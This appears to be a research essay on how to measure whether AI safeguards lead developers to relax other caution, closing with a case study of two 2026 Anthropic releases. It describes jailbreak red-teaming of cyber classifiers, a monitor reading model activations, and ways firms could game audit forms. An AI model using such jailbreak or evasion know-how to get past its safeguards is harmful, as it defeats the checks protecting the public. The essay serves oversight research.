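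Suppose a developer has built a new classifier and will learn next week how well it resists attack. Before the results arrive, the managers responsible for the release fill in a short form twice, first assuming the classifier works and then assuming they have none. Each time, they enter the release date, who will get access, and how many hours of testing they will order. They send both forms to an outside body, such as a university, which later compares them with what the company does.

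The difference between the two plans estimates how much the safeguard changes the developer's conduct. Both plans are for the same model in the same month, with the same rivals, so capability growth and competition can't explain the difference. The form would also preserve the original release date, which outsiders didn't have when OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra.

Researchers can also calculate an offset ratio from the form if independent experts estimate the risk of each plan. For example, the experts might put the risk of serious misuse at 10 percent under the no-classifier plan and at 6 percent under the same plan with the classifier added. They might put it at 7 percent under the plan the managers would actually follow with a working classifier, because that plan includes less testing. The offset ratio would then be (7 − 6) / (10 − 6), or 0.25. Researchers can't calculate the ratio if the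 managers would release nothing without the classifier.

Managers should also mark which parts of each plan their safety framework requires. If the framework forbids a release without the classifier, the gap between the two dates comes from a condition the developer had already set. Evidence of compensation then has to come from choices the framework leaves open, such as how long to test for manipulation.

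American medicine has used a similar form on a large scale. In 2006, Medicare, the public health insurer for older people, began paying for PET scans (which help doctors locate tumors) for many more cancers. As a condition of payment, the doctor had to record in a national registry how they would manage the patient "if PET were not available", and then record a new plan after the scan (Hillner, Liu and colleagues, 2007, *The National Oncologic PET Registry (NOPR)*). By July 2007 the registry had complete data on 42,852 scans. *Impact of positron emission tomography/computed tomography and positron emission tomography (PET) alone* (Hillner, Siegel and colleagues, 2008) analyzed the first 22,975 and found that doctors had changed their plans in 36.5 percent of cases.

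People do not always do what they plan, however. *Intended versus inferred management after PET for cancer restaging* (Hillner, Tosteson and colleagues, 2013) compared doctors' plans for 8,460 patients after a PET scan with insurance claims over the next 30 days. The claims confirmed 66 percent of plans for radiation but only 46 percent of plans for surgery. About a quarter of the patients whose doctors planned only to watch them received treatment. Nobody could check what the doctors would have done without the scan, and a study that compared AI developers' plans with their conduct would have the same gap.

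### How a company could game the form

A company that wanted to hide compensation could enter the same cautious plan twice and then release early. The outside body would notice. One broken plan may have an innocent cause, but a series of releases that all came earlier than planned would be hard to explain away. Misstating the no-classifier plan is less risky for the company because, if the classifier works, nobody will see what the company would have done without it. The company could claim that it would have released just as early anyway, though it would then be admitting that it was willing to release without protection. Or it could advertise the classifier by claiming that it would otherwise have waited six months.

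When a classifier fails its tests, researchers can compare the company's no-classifier plan with what the company does. If a company repeatedly wrote that it would delay release if it had no working classifier and then released anyway, researchers should distrust its other forms. The check is imperfect because managers may also learn something about the model's dangers from a failed test.

Managers could also wait to fill in the form until they have heard how the tests are going. The Medicare rule made this possible, because clinics could enter the first form until midnight on the day of the scan. In another trial, reported in *Impact of FDG-PET findings on decisions regarding patient management strategies*, doctors faxed their initial plan to a data center before the scan. An AI developer should likewise send its form before tests of the safeguard begin.

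That is still too late to catch some compensation, because a developer that expects to have a good classifier may decide a year earlier to train a stronger model. Managers should therefore fill in another form before training starts. The form may also change the conduct it records, because managers who have written down 30 days of testing may feel bound to do all 30. To estimate this effect, a researcher could request forms for a randomly chosen half of a developer's releases and compare testing times between the two halves.

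### Choosing releases for audit by lottery

In a random audit, a regulator uses a lottery to choose which releases get a deeper inspection. Auditors then collect data on testing hours, skipped tests and late changes to safeguards from the company's internal records. As with the factory lotteries, the releases chosen and those not chosen should be equally dangerous on average.

From 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to have an annual audit, so the state can't compare audited developers with unaudited ones. It could still randomize how closely the auditor examines each model, which area of risk the auditor focuses on, or the month of the visit. A developer may release several models in a year, and a lottery could pick the one or two to examine most closely.

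*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale that could help define this difference in depth. Its lowest assurance level corresponds to the best current practice. At the next level, auditors get more private information and rely less on the company's statements. Auditors could examine every release at the lower level and a random half at the higher one. A lottery among releases could not randomize the part of the higher level that concerns the company as a whole, such as how its leaders make safety decisions.

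Illinois has not set up such a lottery. The developer hires and pays the auditor but can't make payment depend on the findings, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins describes the audit as covering compliance with the whole act, while DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes it as covering only the section on safety frameworks. The state's emergency management agency can issue guidance (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026) and might use it to recommend a lottery. Auditors could also adopt one voluntarily and describe it in the methodology section that the law requires in their reports.

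The timing of the draw determines what the study measures. If the regulator announces the selected releases before testing starts, researchers can see how developers react to the prospect of an audit. Suppose a developer would normally spend 100 hours testing each of two models but, on learning that auditors will examine the first, spends 120 hours on that one and 80 on the other. The audited model gets 40 more hours than the unaudited one, but total testing does not change. Researchers therefore need the developer's total hours as well as the difference between audited and unaudited models.

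If the regulator instead chooses models to audit at random after their release, the developer can't have treated the selected models differently. The audits then accurately measure conduct across all releases, including tests that system cards omit. They still don't show whether a safeguard caused that conduct, because the regulator randomizes audits rather than safeguards. In a study of compensation, the audits would mainly provide reliable outcome data for other study designs.

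A lottery within each developer can also detect smaller effects with the same number of releases. With the same invented figures as before (six developers, four releases each, and a standard deviation of 40 days), comparing three developers with the other three could detect an effect of about 63 days. If the regulator instead selects two of each developer's four releases, lasting differences between companies no longer affect the comparison, and the smallest detectable effect falls to about 38 days. But the same managers handle all four releases, so an audit of one may change how they treat the rest.

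Auditors can get larger samples by randomly selecting decisions inside a company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether staff still understand research that AI has automated, with some of the audits chosen at random. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17). If only 5 percent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. These figures assume that failures are independent, which is doubtful when one hurried team produces most of them. Measuring whether failures became more common after a safeguard was introduced takes far more audits than detecting a single failure.

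The body that runs the lottery must be able to resist companies that want to be left out. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety center were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Publishing the full list of eligible releases and the method of the draw would make tampering easier to spot.

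### Introducing a safety tool team by team

A company can introduce a new safety tool to its staff in random order. Suppose it has 24 engineering teams and a tool that scans new code for security flaws. Six randomly chosen teams get the tool in January, six more in February, and so on until April. The teams still waiting serve as the comparison group. This resembles the spread of seat belt laws, except that the dates are random.

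The company's researchers would run the study, preferably with an outside statistician who holds the random order. They would measure shortcuts, such as merging code that no person has reviewed or switching off a slow check, and testing effort, such as the number of tests each team writes. Software teams already record much of this. The measurements must not come from the tool itself, because a tool that detects more shortcuts would make the teams using it look more careless.

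The tool should first record flaws without alerting anyone, to show how useful it would be if nobody changed their behavior. Suppose reviewers check a random sample of code and find 10 serious flaws per 1,000 changes, and the tool catches half of them. If engineers carried on as before, 5 flaws would get through. Once the engineers can see the tool's alerts, they test less and write 12 flaws per 1,000 changes, so 6 get through. The offset ratio is (6 − 5) / (10 − 5), or 0.2. If the tool caught 90 percent of flaws, the same increase in flaws written would give a ratio of only about 0.02.

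*Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of chatbot users, shows why the random order matters. Participants completed a survey after one week, turned on visible safety warnings for a second week, and then answered another survey about their trust in and use of chatbots. A change between the surveys could come from the warnings, from another week of practice, or from having thought about safety while answering the first survey. With random start dates, researchers could measure the effects of practice and repeated surveys in people still waiting for the warnings.

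Teams in the same company share code and talk to each other, so the tool may affect teams that don't have it yet. A team that expects the tool in April may also put off checks in March, which would make the teams already using it look more careful. A more serious limitation is that engineers don't usually decide when to release a model. Researchers could find that every team stayed careful and miss that executives, reassured by the tool, brought the launch forward by a month.

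### Asking staff about imaginary releases

Researchers can ask professionals about invented releases, which tests reactions to a safeguard without withholding it from anyone. Each participant reads a one-page description of a model and chooses a launch date, an audience and a testing budget. The researchers randomly vary the strength of the safeguards, the model's capability, and whether a rival is about to launch. In practice, dangerous models tend to get strong safeguards, but a scenario can pair a dangerous model with weak safeguards or a less dangerous model with strong ones. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), which used such scenarios to study attitudes to AI-assisted writing, mentions that this method lets researchers examine situations that would be unethical to create.

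No published experiment appears to have varied safeguards in this way with AI practitioners. The test for risk compensation in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* would be easy to adapt, but its subjects were language models. The closest experiment with comparable professionals is *The Risk-Taking Software Engineer* (Graf-Vlachy, 2023), which surveyed 124 software engineers. The framing of a choice substantially changed how much risk they took, while none of five broad personality traits was reliably linked to their risk-taking. This suggests a scenario's wording could affect the answers as much as the safeguard does, so researchers should test several wordings.

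*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* did vary the danger in its laboratory race. The 338 participants, recruited online, faced a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent of losing their earnings. If people compensate, they should choose the unsafe option more often when the maximum risk is lower. The planned comparison, between 60 and 90 percent, found no significant difference. Unsafe choices seemed more common in the 10 percent condition, which the researchers added later, but from the second round on the difference was not significant after adjusting for other factors. The rival's behavior was a better predictor. Among participants who had just played safe and were level with their rival, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen the unsafe option. That result came from an exploratory analysis, and the participants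 risked only their own payment.

An experiment with AI staff could be fairly small. Suppose 124 people rate their willingness to release a model from 0 to 100, and their answers have a standard deviation of 30. If half of them see a scenario with a strong safeguard and half see one with a weak safeguard, the smallest detectable difference is about 15 points. If each person instead judges eight scenarios, four with each safeguard, and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.4, the smallest detectable difference falls to about 4 points. However, someone who reads eight versions will probably guess what the study is about.

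People may also give the answer they think a responsible employee should give, especially if their employer might see it. Anonymous answers reduce that problem, but a questionnaire still differs from a real launch, where a group with revenue and reputations at stake makes the decision.

### Secrecy, observation and the right to publish

Developers may behave differently when they know that someone is watching. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers unannounced visits, which could let evaluators see normal conditions instead of ones the company has prepared for review. But such visits may be difficult and costly because evaluators need security vetting, staff have to be available at short notice, and a developer might have to pause a large training run. Surprise may also add little when the evidence, such as reliably dated test logs, is hard to manipulate. The paper suggests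 regular assessments, with follow-up reviews when the risks change materially.

Companies have partly legitimate reasons for secrecy, since a description of how a safeguard failed could help attackers or competitors. In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman said they would welcome outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, that responded with conditions for doing so. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing trade secrets.

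If companies can block publication, the published evidence can be biased even when every study is honest. Suppose ten studies find offset ratios that average 0.3, and companies block the four highest, which average 0.6. The six published studies then average 0.1. Researchers could prevent this by registering each study publicly before it begins and agreeing with the company that it may remove technical details but not the main estimate or its margin of error.

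The Illinois law solves only part of the problem. Auditors can see everything they reasonably need, but the developer may forbid them to copy documents or take notes. The developer also redacts the published version of the audit report, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. According to DLA Piper, no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The developer must keep that report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so a researcher could use it later if the company agreed.

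Withholding a safeguard raises a harder ethical problem. A company should not remove a classifier it believes to be effective from half its releases, because the people an attack might harm have not agreed to take part. It can more easily justify randomly assigning extra inspections, or randomizing the order in which teams get a tool that it can't install everywhere at once. If the tool clearly prevents serious harm, the company should stop the study and give every team the tool.

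Employees need protection too. In the PET registry, researchers could use a case only if both the patient and the doctor consented, as they did in about 86 percent of cases. An employee may find it harder to refuse an employer, so an outside body should collect consent and keep employees' names from management.

### Information gained for the access required

| Design | What outsiders need to see | What it measures |
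|---|---|---|
| Recorded intentions | One form for each release, and the release that followed | How a safeguard changes managers' plans for a real model |
| Random audits | Test records, internal logs and staff | Actual conduct, and reactions to audits |
| Staggered rollout | Work logs and a sample of code | How engineers react to a tool |
| Scenario experiment | Nothing confidential | How staff react to imaginary safeguards |

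Recording managers' intentions provides the most information relative to the access it requires. Scenario experiments need less access, and researchers could start one now, but they don't observe a real release. The form on which managers record their intentions covers release timing and red-teaming depth for the most important decisions. The outside body can keep it sealed until the model is public, when the planned launch date is less sensitive. The estimates depend on managers being honest about a plan they may never carry out, so an auditor should compare a random sample of forms with internal messages from the same weeks.

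Developers also need a reason to fill in the form. Medicare could refuse to pay for a scan without it, but no one has comparable leverage over an AI release. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, and a government could also make the form a condition of purchase.

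## A worked case: Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Two Anthropic releases in 2026 are a good test of how much a researcher can learn from public documents when nobody has recorded managers' intentions. In April the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. On June 9, 63 days later, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with new safeguards. Risk compensation could explain this sequence, but so could several other motives.

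### The April decision

Anthropic first let its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview widely on February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. Later tests showed a sudden improvement at writing exploits, working attacks on security flaws. In one test on the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*). *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability one of the main reasons Anthropic restricted the model's release.

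Anthropic's April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, that would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organizations got access.

Anthropic had two reasons for holding back. Criminals could misuse a public model, though this would matter less once safeguards worked. Anthropic also wanted to give defenders a head start before similar models spread, the reason Carlini and colleagues emphasize. That reason would no longer apply once defenders had fixed their software or rivals had caught up, whether or not Anthropic had built any safeguards.

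Anthropic added in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. A coder therefore can't find the condition for a wider release in the company's safety framework, and has to look at what Anthropic promised in April.

| April statement | Position on June 9 |
|---|---|
| No plan for a general release of Mythos Preview | Kept, but Fable 5's underlying model is at least as good at most hacking tests |
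| New safeguards to start with an upcoming Opus model | Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had cyber blocks, which Opus 4.6 lacked |
| A public report on Project Glasswing within 90 days | First update after 45 days |
| General-release models to block prohibited cyber uses and most high-risk dual uses | Fable 5's classifiers cover both |
| Progress on safeguards before offering such models at scale | New classifiers, but no pass mark from April to judge them by |

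### What happened before the June release

Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. The bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and patching them. On June 2, Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

OpenAI probably released GPT-5.5 during these two months. In April, DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.4. By June, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, was calling GPT-5.5 the strongest fully public model in its tests of expert-level hacking tasks. A proper study would need the exact launch dates of GPT-5.5 and other rival models from the companies' own announcements.

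Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which went to Project Glasswing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted. In Fable 5, a monitor reads the model's internal activity for signs of hacking and passes anything suspicious to a second AI system, which helps decide whether to block it. When a request is blocked in Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Similar classifiers cover biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model. Anthropic found that they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

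Anthropic tested the cyber safeguards with an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns with the model in each run and could go back or start over when blocked. Anthropic reports that the attacker completed 73 percent of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57 percent with Opus 4.8 and 5 percent with Fable 5. In a public contest, outsiders made about 100,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most hacking tasks at once. The contest used Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, not Fable 5.

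AISI's testers got further, finding a jailbreak within a few hours that worked on single questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several steps of an attack, but not reliably a complete one. AISI cautioned that these were interim results from a "compressed testing window" and did not measure how robust the safeguards were. AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

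### Did Anthropic keep to a plan?

The public record best fits planned conditional release, in which a developer announces a condition and releases the model once it is met. Anthropic announced the order of events in April and largely followed it. But outsiders can't check either version of the condition it gave. In April the company wrote that it needed to "make progress" on safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs. In June it said it had promised safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse", which is a stricter standard.

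The closest thing to a pass mark is a statement in Fable 5's system card that Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI made partial progress in less time. Another outside tester took five days to adapt an existing attack so that it completed one of the harder tasks. Whether the safeguards passed depends on whether a partial or narrow jailbreak counts as a failure. Anthropic published the standard on the day of the release, so outsiders can't tell whether it was set before the test results came in. A dated internal document stating the pass mark would settle this, but none is public.

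### Signs of compensation

If Anthropic was compensating, the signs should appear in decisions that its April promises did not settle. One possible sign is that it released the model before AISI had finished testing. The other results may have reassured managers that the remaining tests were unnecessary. But managers may have always planned to let AISI continue testing after the launch, and only the original test schedule would show which explanation is right.

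Compensation could also appear in harms that the new classifiers do not cover. Anthropic found that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had, and that it needed improvement in some areas of child safety. The company largely dealt with these problems in its own app by changing the standing instructions it gives the model, and left the rest for future training. This would be evidence of compensation if Anthropic had accepted a smaller decline in earlier releases, but that is hard to check because its internal launch criteria are not public.

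Work on the safeguards may also have drawn staff from other safety work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams, but it does not identify those teams. Moving people from product teams would have increased total safety work, whereas moving them from other safety teams would have offset some of the gain in cybersecurity with losses elsewhere, even if nobody had become more tolerant of risk.

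Anthropic's handling of biology requests is evidence against compensation. Anthropic was less sure than before that its model fell short of the threshold for new biological weapons, and it responded by blocking most biology requests instead of a narrow set. It loosened those blocks in August and some of the cyber blocks in September. But it had announced in June that it would reduce false alarms after the launch, so these changes are as ambiguous as the launch itself.

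### Competition, or a new view of the danger

Anthropic wrote that its priority was a safe release at the earliest possible date, and that it accepted "overly broad safeguards" to achieve this. So at least some of the harm from haste was to users with harmless requests, not to the public's safety. Anthropic was also not trying to catch up, since by its own account, which Axios reported, Fable 5 beat OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models on every benchmark. But a company with a lead still has a reason to sell its model before the lead disappears. To show that rivals affected the date, a researcher would need Anthropic's planned launch date from before and after GPT-5.5 appeared, or managers' messages from those weeks, neither of which is public.

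The public evidence is strongest against the idea that Anthropic had decided the model was less dangerous than it first thought. Mythos 5 produced a working Firefox exploit in 88.4% of trials, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 8.8% for Opus 4.8. AISI judged the two Mythos models similar overall. The day before the launch, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported new Anthropic research showing that Mythos Preview could turn newly disclosed flaws into exploits in hours instead of weeks.

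The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls the program "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, the April restriction may have been less of a sacrifice for safety than it appeared, and the June release may have been less of a relaxation. The test results partly support him. Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent on a benchmark for reproducing known flaws, modestly above Opus 4.8's 78.1 percent. But the gap is much larger in writing exploits, the ability that Cheng and colleagues said worried them most.

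Cost is another possible reason for Mythos Preview's limited release. Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a user sends to Fable 5 and $25 for Mythos Preview. A model that is cheaper to run is easier to offer to everyone, so Anthropic might have limited access to Mythos Preview for a while even if the model had been harmless. Anthropic did not give this as a reason, and its computing costs are private.

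### The interruption in June

Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. A US official confirmed the order, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone until July 1.

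Anthropic reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It still added a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless requests. This shock leaves a study of compensation with only three days of normal use after the release. It also means that the July safeguards partly reflect government pressure, so a researcher should not treat them as Anthropic's free choice.

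### How many new users would cancel the safeguards?

Even if Anthropic kept to its plan exactly, total risk could have risen, because far more people got access. Suppose, hypothetically, that a group of users would cause 1 unit of expected harm without safeguards, and safeguards cut the harm per user by 90 percent. If the number of users stayed the same, expected harm would fall to 0.1 units. The offset ratio, which is the share of that reduction lost because conduct changed, depends on how much the number of users grows.

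| Users, compared with before | Expected harm | Offset ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 times | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 10 times | 1 | 1 |
| 20 times | 2 | 2.11 |

For 5 times the users, the calculation is (0.5 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or about 0.44. The break-even increase in users is 1 divided by the share of harm that remains, which is tenfold for a 90 percent cut and a thousandfold for a 99.9 percent cut.

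The real increase was probably much larger than twentyfold. About 200 organizations had joined or been invited to join Project Glasswing by early June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". If each organization had 1,000 people using the model, 200 million would be a thousandfold increase. But many of those 200 million may have had access to Fable 5 and never used it.

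The automated attacker's success rate fell from 57 percent with Opus 4.8 to 5 percent with Fable 5, a drop of 91 percent. That is close to the 90 percent cut, but it would be a mistake to use it here, because both models had safeguards and the success rate measures how often one persistent attacker completes fairly simple tasks, not how much harm an average user causes.

The number of users is also a crude measure of exposure. Serious criminals are a tiny minority and have good reason to sign up early, so doubling the number of users later may add few attackers. A foreign government that stole the model would not appear in the count.

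### Vetted users and defenders

In the table, new users are as likely to cause harm as the old ones. This is clearly wrong, because Anthropic had vetted its first users. Suppose a vetted user is a hundredth as likely to cause harm as a member of the public. The vetted group again causes 1 unit of harm without safeguards. Ten times as many ordinary users would cause 1,000 units without safeguards and 100 with them. The offset ratio is then (100 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or 111, compared with 1 in the simpler calculation.

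Even that calculation overstates the safeguards' benefit. Anthropic did not block Mythos Preview's partners, because they needed the model's hacking skills for their work. If access had stayed restricted, the new classifiers would have prevented almost no harm. The change in risk is therefore a better measure than the ratio, as it is for any safeguard that makes a release possible. In this example, risk rises from 1 unit to 100, or to 101 if the vetted users keep their access.

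Benefits to defenders could lower the total, but only if they come from the wider release itself. The partners would have gone on finding flaws with a restricted model whether or not the public got Fable 5, so that benefit is the same in every term of the offset ratio and cancels out. If, in the tenfold case, public access prevented 0.3 units of harm, the ratio would fall from 1 to (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.9, or 0.67. For cybersecurity, the benefit from wider release is probably small, since Fable 5 routes hacking questions to Opus 4.8, which was already available.

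Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. Schneier observes that almost none of the flaws in Anthropic's report had been patched. A patch can help attackers for a while, because they can study it to learn where the flaw was, and users have less time to install it when a model writes exploits in hours.

### What one case can settle

The case is good evidence that at least some developers still have caution to relax. Anthropic had a model it could have sold widely, but says it waited for better safeguards. If that is true, improving the safeguards brought the release forward, and people who work on safeguards should expect this effect. The earlier release did not necessarily make the public less safe.

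Outsiders can't calculate an offset ratio because they don't know what the company would have done in June if the classifiers had failed. It might have kept the model restricted all year, or released it a month later with weaker protection because a rival had done so. In the second case, the classifiers made the public safer regardless of how many users Fable 5 gained.

The explanations can also all be partly true. A company can set a condition in good faith, hurry to meet it because of its rivals, and then test other dangers less because the main one seems under control. Planned conditional release has the most support here and a revised view of the danger has the least, but the public record doesn't show how much each of the rest contributed. A pass mark published in April, such as a requirement that AISI's experts fail to complete a full attack in five days, would have let outsiders check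 whether Anthropic waited for the result.
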